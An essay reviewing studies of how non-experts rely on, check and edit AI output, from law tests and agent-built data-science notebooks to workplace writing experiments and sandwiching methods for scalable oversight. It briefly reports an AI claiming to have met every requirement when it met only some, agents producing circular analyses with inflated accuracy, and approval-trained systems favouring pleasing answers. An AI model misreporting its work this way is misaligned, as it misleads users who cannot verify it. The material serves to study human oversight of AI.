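If an AI is right more often than its user, and the user can't tell when it is wrong, the user does best by following it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a strong version of this view, called "AI preemptionism", in which the output of an AI system that is a recognised authority on a subject should replace the user's own reasons, much as a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis.

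The law-test experiments partly support this. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, people using it averaged 13.0 in one experiment and 13.3 in the other, and people without it averaged 9.7. Copying every ChatGPT answer would have worked slightly better than using it as participants did, and much better than working alone. Participants overestimated their scores, but they were still right to rely on ChatGPT.

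Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. That seems too strong, since participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to trip up the model. A correct answer won ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, so answering was better than declining whenever the answer had more than a 50% chance of being right. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100. At that level of confidence, answering was a reasonable bet, and their mistake was to trust the AI so much on this kind of question.

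Reasonable deference depends on knowing how reliable the AI is at the task in hand, but people tend to generalise too readily. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes how they take success in one area as evidence of competence in others. This often works with humans, because many of our skills draw on the same general abilities. But a chatbot that explains a film's plot perfectly may be unable to identify the colour of a turtle in the film.

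### Separating deference from failure to notice

Counting the wrong answers people accept from an AI can't show whether they weighed its record or never thought to doubt it, because both groups will accept many of the same wrong answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish good advice from bad, then compares their results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task.

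Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its users would get half of any set of questions right on their own. One user rejects exactly the 20 wrong answers, replaces them with their own, and ends up with 90 right. Another rejects 20 answers at random, keeps 64 of the AI's right answers, adds 10 of their own, and ends up with 74. Both followed the AI equally often, so their scores differ only because the first user could tell right answers from wrong ones. Like the novice reviewer in the earlier example, the second user would have done better by changing nothing, which would have left 80 right, so letting all 20 errors through can be rational.

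Some studies now collect the data needed to make this distinction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 80 people answer law-test questions with advice from ChatGPT-5 and measured their agreement with correct advice separately from their recovery from wrong advice.

People who defer for good reasons should also follow the AI less as they see it make more mistakes, and decline to answer more often as the consequences of errors get worse. So far, the evidence that they do this is mixed. Participants became warier when they got feedback, and people with AI did somewhat better when paid for accuracy. But in the experiment with feedback, 61% accepted the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. This is hard to defend when there are only two options, because four errors in a row are a reason to choose the other one.

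In a clearer test, researchers would tell people how reliable the AI is and vary both that figure and the penalty for errors. If a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 90 cents, answering would pay only above 90% confidence, so people who were 74% sure should decline. If they still answered, rational deference would no longer explain it. Researchers should also give the same outputs to novices and specialists, to show which errors a novice could have noticed and which require knowledge novices lack.

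## What do novices change when they revise AI output?

In several recent studies, people working with AI output in fields they didn't know well revised a fair amount, mostly to make the work suit their purpose, but they seldom found errors that take specialist knowledge or a close check to see. For example, a tenant who gets a legal letter from an AI will probably edit it before sending it, perhaps to soften the tone, correct a date or mention a broken boiler.

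### A model of who will leave

Ma and colleagues gave 20 participants a real hiring test for data scientists at a large American software company. The participants, all from one technology company, had 30 minutes and an AI agent (GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6), whereas job candidates had several days and no AI. They had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on working habits such as weekly hours of meetings and email. The data did not show who had left. Participants were told this in the instructions, along with the fact that dealing with the gap was part of the task.

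A predictive model normally learns from past cases whose outcome is known, and data scientists call the recorded outcome the label. Here there was no label, so participants had to invent a stand-in. When an agent received only the instructions, it did this in a way that made the whole analysis circular, an error known as label leakage. With a made-up rule, it goes like this:

1. The agent picks some plausible signs that a person might leave, such as working late and having few meetings.
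2. It turns them into a rule. Anyone with more than ten evening hours and fewer than five meeting hours a week counts as having left.
3. It trains a model to predict this label from the same evening hours and meeting hours.
4. It tests the model and reports an accuracy of 90% or more.

The model has only learned the agent's rule. Let x stand for an employee's working habits and z for whether they really left. The agent makes up a label, y = g(x), and trains a model f to match it. The accuracy is the share of employees for whom f(x) = g(x), which doesn't depend on z. The model could score 100% even if working late had nothing to do with leaving. Testing it on employees held back from the training doesn't help, because the same rule produced their labels.

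Someone who saw the problem could leave the variables used to build the label out of the model, or build the label from a later period than the one used for prediction. They would still have to explain that the result was only a demonstration until the company supplied records of real departures.

Participants submitted their work as notebooks, documents that combine code, results and commentary. Of the 20 notebooks, 15 contained a trained model and 11 had label leakage. None of those 11 participants noticed the leakage. The table separates experts from novices by how they rated their own data-science experience and confidence, regardless of job title.

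| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 | 6 |
| Trained a model | 6 | 9 |
| Trained a model with label leakage | 4 | 7 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |

The validity score measures how well a notebook dealt with the missing label, built a stand-in for it, avoided leakage and tested the model. The understanding score comes from five questions about the participant's own work, such as what the label was made of.

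Experts were little better protected against leakage than novices, but they understood their own work better. Four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, compared with one of ten novices. The only participants who recognised the circularity were two experts, both data scientists. Some experts also understood very little. One handed the job to three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

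Novices' notebooks were nevertheless more complete, by 14.6 percentage points on average. Two designers delivered everything the instructions required but scored zero on understanding. Another designer spent the session asking the agent what things meant and built almost nothing. Across the whole group, the notebooks of people with high understanding scores were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Half an hour may have been too short to both build the model and understand it.

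Before they started, participants rated how much they trusted AI with this kind of work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in their output at the end (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with how they had used AI, but their notebooks were not measurably more complete or more valid. An author's confidence therefore gives a colleague who receives such a notebook little assurance of its quality.

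Ma and colleagues offer all this as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Twenty people from one company did one task with one agent, and the difference in validity between experts and novices could easily be due to chance. The researchers also designed the task to produce label leakage, so the 11 notebooks don't show how often novices' analyses go wrong in general.

### Which flaws people catch without AI

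In the exercises without AI, participants edited a plan and then criticised a finished notebook. Both concerned a different question, namely which employees used an AI assistant and whether using it was related to time spent in meetings and on email. Ma and colleagues had planted eight flaws. The first five in the table appeared in both the plan and the notebook, and the last three only in the notebook.

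| Planted flaw | People who caught it at all (of 20) | People who caught it in the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped employees who never used the assistant, leaving no comparison group | 14 | 5 |
| Measured use in only one way, though other measures were available | 12 | 8 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 12 | 9 |
| Made a bar chart of correlations the main exhibit for managers | 8 | 4 |
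| Treated an arbitrary correlation threshold as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| Scaled a chart so that tiny correlations looked very different | 3 | 3 |
| Described steps that the code did not carry out | 0 | 0 |
| Never stated that the analysis had found no relationship | 0 | 0 |

Participants were best at spotting questionable choices that the text stated openly, and worst at spotting problems that required comparing the text with the code or the numbers. In one such case, the correlations were about −0.005, effectively zero, but the write-up only explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant. All 20 participants, including the experts, missed this.

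The contrast looks larger than it is in the first column because people had two chances to catch each of the first five flaws and only one to catch each of the others. In the notebook alone, two to nine people caught each of the first five, and zero to three caught each of the rest.

People's objections also depended on their profession. Designers questioned the purpose of the analysis and commented on its visuals. Product managers asked about the deliverable and its audience, while data scientists and software engineers started with the method. So a novice at data science may still make useful changes. A designer, for example, can fix a confusing chart, but that won't correct a wrong calculation and may make it more convincing.

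### What students say they changed

Shakiba and Chaffey collected journals from 145 first-year students about their ordinary coursework over a semester. The students documented 962 exchanges with AI and rated 82% of the outputs perfect. They reported 172 interventions, most of which concerned whether the output suited its purpose rather than whether it was correct.

In 149 cases the description was clear enough to tell what the student had done. They edited the output in 51.0% of these, changed the prompt in 28.2%, asked the AI for clarification in 13.4% and rejected the output in 7.4%. When editing, they mostly selected, simplified, rearranged or tailored what the AI had written. Only eight of the 172 interventions drew on documents, references or other evidence, and only 12 diagnosed a specific error.

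Errors may still have been as common as fitness problems, because the journals contain only what students noticed. If students noticed 20 of 30 unfit outputs but only five of 30 incorrect ones, their journals would show four times as many fitness problems as errors. Nobody independently checked the outputs for problems the students missed.

The journal form may have added to the problem, because students had to describe an intervention only if they rated an output as flawed. A "perfect" rating saved them some writing, and any changes they made to "perfect" outputs could go unrecorded. The course also focused on requirements and design, where much of the work is deciding what suits a project. A statistics course might have produced a different mix.

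Students were about 0.4 points less confident in their evaluation, on a five-point scale, when they had found a minor flaw. This could be sensible, since finding one problem is a reason to suspect others. It also means that the most confident students had often found nothing wrong.

### Who checks, and why people stop

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting AI. A third had no programming background, a third were beginners who had done some coursework or small projects, and a third were professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The only people who said they never check it had no programming background.

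The groups differed most in what they did when something broke. Non-coders were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging the code themselves, and more likely than either of the other groups to give up because they could not understand the code.

The groups otherwise had similar opinions of the quality of AI-written code, and similar proportions said they test or review it carefully. But they may mean different things by "carefully". A professional might read the code and try unusual inputs, while a non-coder might click through the finished app. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that people at every level know AI-written code can be faulty, but that less experienced people are less able to act on this. If so, general warnings about bugs won't help non-coders much, because they still won't know where to look for them.

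People who wrote more code without AI checked more often and prompted again less often. Once the researchers accounted for how much code people wrote without AI and for two measures of AI use, whether someone was a non-coder or a professional no longer predicted their answers. Writing code oneself is a large part of what makes someone a professional programmer, so this result is hardly evidence that expertise is irrelevant. The survey also relied on people's descriptions of themselves. A quarter of those the researchers could match to a questionnaire from four weeks earlier had put themselves in a different group then.

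People who can check AI output may still decide not to. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Participants checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, and when the AI had done well before. One described looking closely at first and then deciding, "I can offload this. Let it do it."

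Some interviewees knew they were checking too little and called it a lack of discipline. Others realised this only afterwards. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, but novices who cannot recognise errors will seldom get such a warning. Interviewees could also be busy without evaluating anything, as when they approved commands, typed "yes" or "no", or told the agent that something hadn't worked.

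Output that looks finished may also discourage users from questioning it. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when its model Claude produced something such as an app or a document, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. The differences are small, and people may ask for finished products for tasks where they feel less need to question the output.

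After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python built small programs with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. When participants missed a defect, they usually still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

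One program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge did not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases they made only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

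### Kinds of revision

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) kept an unusually detailed log of the changes that 30 first-time describers made to AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind people what is happening in a video. The drafts covered five short videos. Some came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and others from a system that followed professional guidelines.

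Much of the editing was superficial. With the cruder drafts, people deleted an average of 11 passages per session, mostly to remove repeated information. They also reworded descriptions of cooking as direct instructions. Such changes can make a description much better to listen to, but people can make them without checking whether it is accurate. People also tended to keep the draft's terms. One person added a missing action to a scene from the film *Tangled* but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did.

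Novices can also add context that the AI lacked. One of the students in Sydney, dissatisfied with a generic answer about a medical device, told the AI more about the device and the task. The tenant can likewise tell the AI the history of their dispute. Novices probably have the most to contribute here, because they often know their own situation better than a specialist would.

Even so, a draft can distract editors from what it leaves out. Both AI drafts for one cooking video omitted half a teaspoon of baking powder, which was shown in on-screen text. Of the 16 people who described that video from scratch, 14 mentioned it. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the cruder draft did. These groups are small, but people busy deleting repetition may well have less attention left for the video.

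A third response is to prompt the AI again. Sun, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation*, watched 16 people use AI to reproduce charts with D3, a programming library that half of them barely knew. Everyone could see the target chart, so even the novices could tell when the result was wrong. When the AI kept failing, experts opened the code and fixed it, while novices rewrote the prompt. The AI sometimes met the new request by undoing work it had done for an earlier one.

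People who ask the AI to try again often just pass on an error message. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of published and informal sources, 57% of the sources on working methods described feeding errors or logs back into the next prompt. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study of livestreamed programming in which one non-professional pasted in 31 error messages in a row. This can work if the person can recognise a correct result. Someone who stops once the error messages disappear may end up with a program that runs but gives wrong answers.

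Persistence seems to help in general. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that skilled AI users kept refining the output until they got what they needed, while less skilled users accepted what it gave them. But someone skilled with AI may not know the subject, and can refine an analysis ten times without questioning where its label came from.

Some people ask the AI to find the errors as well as fix them. All three groups in the survey by Fawzy and colleagues tended to agree that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes. In the attrition task, one novice had agents criticise each other's work. Another pasted in the list of required outputs and asked whether the prototype included them all. Both ended up with complete notebooks, and neither noticed the label leakage. The second novice's question would not have revealed it, since a prototype with a circular model can still include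 every item on the list. The AI's answer may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues saw an AI meet only some of the requirements in a prompt but report that it had met them all.

Factual errors are harder for novices to correct. People who edited the audio descriptions fixed some, such as a draft that said paper was folded diagonally when the video showed a horizontal fold. But when a draft gave a quarter turn of the paper as 45 degrees, only one of 13 people fixed the angle, and only two of 15 changed a description that placed a circle around the wrong part of a neuron. Anyone watching closely could have caught the wrong angle, but catching the neuron error took some knowledge of anatomy. Do and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the counts don't show how often people caught errors overall.

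Novices also introduced errors. One AI draft described golden fritters with chili sauce, a detail the AI had taken from the video's YouTube description. An editor who could not see the description, and saw only a red sauce in the video, changed the draft to say that the fritters could be served with ketchup. This mistake was harmless, but needless changes like it are why a novice's revisions can do more harm than good when most of a draft is sound.

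## Can a novice with AI match a specialist?

Novices can miss errors in AI output, and even add some, and still produce better work than they could alone. In the law-test experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people did better with ChatGPT than without it, but no better than ChatGPT alone. The experiments don't show how an expert at these problems would have done.

A novice's AI-aided work can look good or bad depending on whether it is compared with the novice's unaided work, a specialist's work, or work the AI does alone. Few experiments make all three comparisons. Only experiments that compare it with the AI's solo work can show complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

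### The experiment at IG Group

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of employees at IG Group, a British financial company that publishes investing articles on its website. The 12 web analysts wrote these articles as part of their job. The 26 marketing specialists worked in a related area but had not written any. The 40 technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists, had no background in marketing or writing.

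Participants outlined an article, including its structure, keywords and main points, then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tools. Graders scored the work from 1 to 5. The table combines average scores from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026).

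| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline, with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article, with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality, and better ones than the web analysts produced without it. The marketing specialists also wrote articles about as well as the web analysts. The technology specialists did not, and AI barely changed the quality of their articles. Harvard Business Review reports that they scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI, so AI raised their score by 0.04 points at most.

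Across all participants, writing an article took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without, and outlining took 23 minutes instead of 63. If the technology specialists saved as much time as everyone else, they wrote articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time, which may well matter to an employer.

### Knowledge distance

Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute these results to knowledge distance, or how far a worker's own field is from the field of the task. Rand compares it to learning an instrument, where a clarinettist can take up the saxophone fairly easily but would find the violin much harder. The researchers call the point at which AI can no longer close the gap between outsiders and specialists the "GenAI wall". The technology specialists hit this wall when they wrote articles but not when they outlined them, so whether workers hit it depends on the task as well as the distance.

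An outline follows a template, and a novice can see whether it has sensible headings and keywords. Writing the article requires many small decisions about tone, emphasis and audience, which people mostly learn to make through practice. One participant compared outlining to imagining a marathon and writing the article to running one.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes how the technology specialists edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical documentation. They cut what looked like marketing spin, removed calls to action, and shortened articles below the best length for search engines. One data scientist, who did not understand the "catchy hooks" the AI suggested, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Some of these edits would have improved technical documentation, but they made the articles less fit for their purpose, even if not less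 correct.

Olga Pirog, IG's former head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketing specialists knew what good content looked like but lacked experience of writing it. Being better at evaluating articles than producing them may explain why their outlines without AI were no better than the technology specialists' (3.04 and 3.02), even though they were closer to the field. Once the AI produced the text, they could match the web analysts even at writing.

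### What would the AI have scored alone?

None of these accounts includes a score for unedited AI articles, so it is hard to say what the participants contributed. If the unedited articles would have scored 3.9, the technology specialists made them worse by half a point and the other two groups barely changed them, so IG should tell its developers to leave the draft alone. If the unedited articles would have scored 3.4, the technology specialists did no harm and the other two groups added half a point, so IG should have someone from marketing edit the draft.

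The researchers' comments partly support both readings. Candelon and Bojinov write that the technology specialists' edits often made the text worse. But Bojinov told Charter, a publication about work, that in areas people don't understand, "we are just performing at the baseline of the model". Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists copied and pasted what the AI suggested. Perhaps some pasted and others edited. If half of them pasted a draft that scored 3.7 and the other half's edits lowered the score to 3.1, the group would average 3.4.

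Grading the unedited drafts alongside the finished articles would settle this. Another useful test would be to give some technology specialists a one-page guide to what IG's articles need, such as a minimum length and a call to action. If they then wrote as well as the marketing specialists, that would suggest they had lacked only a few facts that can be written down. If they still fell short, that would support the researchers' view that the missing knowledge comes from experience.

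The experiment was also small. If half of the web analysts had AI, the average of 3.96 for those with AI comes from six people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between them and the marketing specialists. The AI tools date from 2024. The graders assessed the articles for clarity and writing competence, so the scores do not measure whether the statements about investing were accurate.

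### Consultants doing data science

A larger experiment from the same year had more encouraging results. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave data-science tasks to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), more than 60% of whom had never coded or knew only the basics. Just over half of the 487 consultants in the final sample had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training in using it for technical problems. The others learned to use Google and programming question-and-answer sites. Each consultant did two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

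| Task | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and combine two datasets in Python | 63 | 14 |
| Check statistical advice and interpret models | 32 | 12 |
| Build a model to predict football matches | 43 | 26 |

ChatGPT closed more than three quarters of the gap in coding, but the coding score is the number of steps a person got right out of ten, and the final answer is correct only if all ten are. Of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT, five got every step right, and nobody without it did. If one bad step makes a list of the five highest-spending customers wrong, a client can't do much with it.

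The first version of the paper described the consultants with ChatGPT as coding as well as the data scientists, because the margin of error around the consultants' average included the data scientists' score. A revised version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, rejects the hypothesis that the consultants performed as well as expert data scientists. Even this comparison favored the consultants, because the data scientists had no AI, whereas the specialists at IG could use it.

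The experiment's designers made sure that ChatGPT would be a useful guide to the tasks but would get them wrong on its own. Consultants who reached a right answer must therefore have contributed something. But because the designers selected tasks for this property, we can't tell from the experiment how often novices improve on AI in ordinary work. Cleaning and joining two datasets is now routine for AI systems, so a repeat of the experiment would need harder tasks.

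Prior coding experience still made a difference. With ChatGPT, consultants who were already comfortable with coding came within five points of the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. Those with the least coding experience gained the most on these two tasks, so ChatGPT narrowed the gap between consultants.

ChatGPT may have widened the gap between competent coders and other consultants on the prediction task. Without it, consultants did about equally badly whatever their coding background. Competent coders with ChatGPT scored 27 points higher than those without it, while the gain across all consultants was 17 points. The coding task came with detailed guidelines, whereas the prediction task left people to choose their own method. This resembles the difference between outlining and writing at IG, where AI also helped outsiders less on the less structured task.

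### When good advice does not help

Users can fail to get the right answer from an AI system that is capable of giving it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. They randomly assigned people to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or another source of their choice, such as a search engine.

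The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance, in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

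Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers. The chatbots had received the whole scenario when tested alone, but participants had to decide what to type. Someone with a sudden, severe headache may not think to mention a stiff neck, though a doctor would want to know about it immediately. The tenant asking for a legal letter may likewise leave out that they paid the deposit to an agent, because they don't know it could matter.

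People using chatbots therefore did worse than the chatbots alone for at least two reasons. Some people failed to get a good answer from the chatbot, and others may have received one but not used it. Better evaluative judgement would help only with the second problem. A chatbot that asked the right questions could help with the first, and newer models may be better at this than the three in the trial.

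In laboratory work, a user who gets good advice also has to carry it out by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks. Of those who had AI as well as the internet, 5.2% finished the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Only nine people finished across both groups, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

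With so few successes, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial does not support the claim that AI had turned novices into competent laboratory workers by mid-2025, but it is consistent with a moderate improvement.

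### Which skills help

Some novices get much more out of AI than others. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) investigated why in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. They had 100 students build small web applications by prompting an AI. The students looked at a sample application, described what they wanted, tried the result and asked for changes, all without seeing the code. A human grader scored the finished applications.

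Students who did better on the computer science test also had higher scores (a correlation of 0.39), as did stronger writers (0.29). Separately, computer science knowledge and writing skill account for about 15% and 8% of the variation in scores, so most of the differences between students had other causes. Computer science knowledge remained a significant predictor after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, so it was not just a sign of being good at tests.

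Computer science may have helped these students, even though they could not see any code, by making them better at breaking an application into parts or giving them a better idea of what to test. Knowing what a program has to keep track of is useful even if someone else writes it. However, the study only measured correlations, so it does not show that a computer science course would make people better at the task.

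Writing skill may help because the AI can work only with what the user tells it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite an analysis of novice programmers' prompts, which found that the information in a prompt mattered more than its technical vocabulary. Replacing vague terms with precise ones made little difference unless the original term meant something else, as when a novice wrote "print" instead of "return". Rewording a prompt without adding information rarely helped, but novices who kept failing often did it. People who respond to every bad result by prompting again may be doing the same.

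Unlike many novices, the students had a sample application that showed them what a good result looked like, and they could compare their own result with it by eye. The tenant has no sample of a correct legal letter for their case. They may get a better draft by describing the dispute clearly and completely, but still be unable to tell whether the rule it cites applies to them.

### Why the findings differ

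Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments comes from what they compared.

| Work by novices with AI | Compared with unaided novices | Compared with specialists | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines at IG | About one point better out of five | Level, when specialists also had AI | No score in the published accounts |
| Technology specialists' articles at IG | About the same | Half a point worse, when specialists also had AI | No score in the published accounts |
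| Consultants' data science | 17 to 49 points better | 12 to 26 points worse, though specialists had no AI | Better in some cases, since AI alone gave wrong answers |
| Medical scenarios | No better | No specialist group | Much worse |
| Laboratory biology | No clear difference | No specialist group | AI could not do the physical work |

People usually see only how AI changes their own work, without a specialist's work to compare it with. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers who worked across two fields found AI most helpful in the one they knew less about. One participant learned little new from it about operations management, her main field, but said that in labour economics it was "also educating me". She may well have been right, but nobody scored the resulting work. People who know little about a field have the most to gain from AI but can still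 do worse than a specialist. At IG, AI raised the outsiders' average scores on the outlines by more than a point, and the web analysts' by only 0.3 points.

The task matters as well, even for people working in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 BCG consultants did work typical of their jobs, some of them with GPT-4. The model helped a lot on 18 tasks within its abilities. On a business problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had an introduction to prompting. But the answers written with AI scored higher for coherence, at 6.9 and 7.3 compared with 5.9, so a client who chose between them on that basis would have tended to pick the wrong ones.

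Scoring can also favour novices or count against them. In the think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues, novices' notebooks were more complete than experts', but the novices understood them less. A grader who checked only for the required outputs would have ranked the novices higher. The prediction task at BCG scored consultants on how close their answers came to the data scientists' answers, so a consultant who found a better method could have lost points.

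All of these results depend on the model. As AI systems improve, anyone who copies their output will get better results, whether or not they can judge it. Novices could catch up with the unaided specialists of 2024 without learning anything about the task. But their edits would also become more likely to make the output worse, as with the hypothetical novice reviewer. If IG repeated its experiment with a current model, the technology specialists' articles might be much better than before and still score lower than the draft they started from.

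## What can a novice rely on besides their own judgement?

A novice who can't improve an AI's draft may do best to leave it unedited, but they still have to decide whether to use it, as the tenant must decide whether to send the letter. People faced this problem long before AI, whenever two doctors or two builders gave them opposite advice, and philosophers have considered what a layperson can reasonably rely on.

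### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, if the layperson has no opinion they would trust to settle the question. They could try to judge the issue themselves, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman instead listed five kinds of evidence for assessing the experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track record. He was writing about people, and some of this evidence is less useful when the expert is an AI system.

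Laypeople usually can't check the technical claims in an expert's argument, but they can watch how two experts argue with each other. If one doctor answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman treats this as inconclusive evidence that the first doctor knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much. AI systems reply quickly and smoothly to almost everything, so this evidence is nearly worthless with them. Users also have no debate to watch unless they find the chatbot an opponent.

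Third-party appraisals such as degrees and licences show a layperson that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge and methods. AI systems have test scores and rankings instead, which are a weaker guide to how well a system will do related tasks because an AI's abilities can be so uneven. The tests also vary in quality. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 40 sets of test questions for an experiment. They rejected some because AI systems already scored too high on them, and others because an AI marked the answers and nobody had checked its marking against human judges. A novice who sees a high score in an advertisement is unlikely to learn whether the test has problems like these.

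Experts who profit from a particular answer deserve less trust. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers want satisfied users, and training on people's approval can push a system towards answers that people like. Novices therefore have reason to discount an AI's praise of its own work. Knowing about this incentive is less useful for choosing between AI systems, because most developers share it, and Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was especially hard for outsiders to detect.

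Goldman thinks that track record may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can't tell today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see who was right. They can also tell whether a repair fixed their air conditioning. AI users can likewise track how often the AI is right when results become obvious. The tenant will find out whether the landlord returns the deposit, although this won't show whether the rule in the letter was real.

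An AI's track record is a limited guide. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser's record affected whether people accepted its answers only when those people learned the correct answers. A short record is also weak evidence. If a quarter of an AI's outputs were flawed, ten in a row would be sound about 6% of the time. The outputs a novice can check may be the ones that are easiest for the AI, and the developer may replace the model the record is based on.

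### Scoring a novice against an expert

To test whether a method helps novices judge an AI's work, researchers need to know which of the AI's outputs are good. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this in 2021, now called "sandwiching". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. A non-expert works with an AI system that can do the task but may not do what people want. An expert, who doesn't help, provides the standard for scoring both the non-expert and the AI. The method succeeds if the non-expert does the task reliably and has good reason to be confident in the result.

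The expert is there only for the experiment. If a method works when researchers can check the answers, people might later use it on questions that no available expert can settle.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this approach in 2022 and found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps because they had more to ask about the harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model, but only if the person knows things the model doesn't, and a novice at the task has little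 such knowledge.

### Using AI to help people judge AI

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether an AI had lied in a conversation or whether its plan was unsafe, and others tested reasoning or factual knowledge. For each item, three people answered without AI help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

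The researchers wanted to know how often people and an AI make different mistakes. Let H = 1 if the people are right and H = 0 if they are wrong, and let A do the same for the AI. They then defined two measures:

- opportunity = P(H = 1, A = 0), the share of items on which the people are right and the AI is wrong
- risk = P(H = 0, A = 1), the share on which the people are wrong and the AI is right

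Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The opportunity, meaning the share of items where the person was right and Sonnet was wrong, was 12.7%. The risk, meaning the share where Sonnet was right and the person was wrong, was 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would therefore have scored 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

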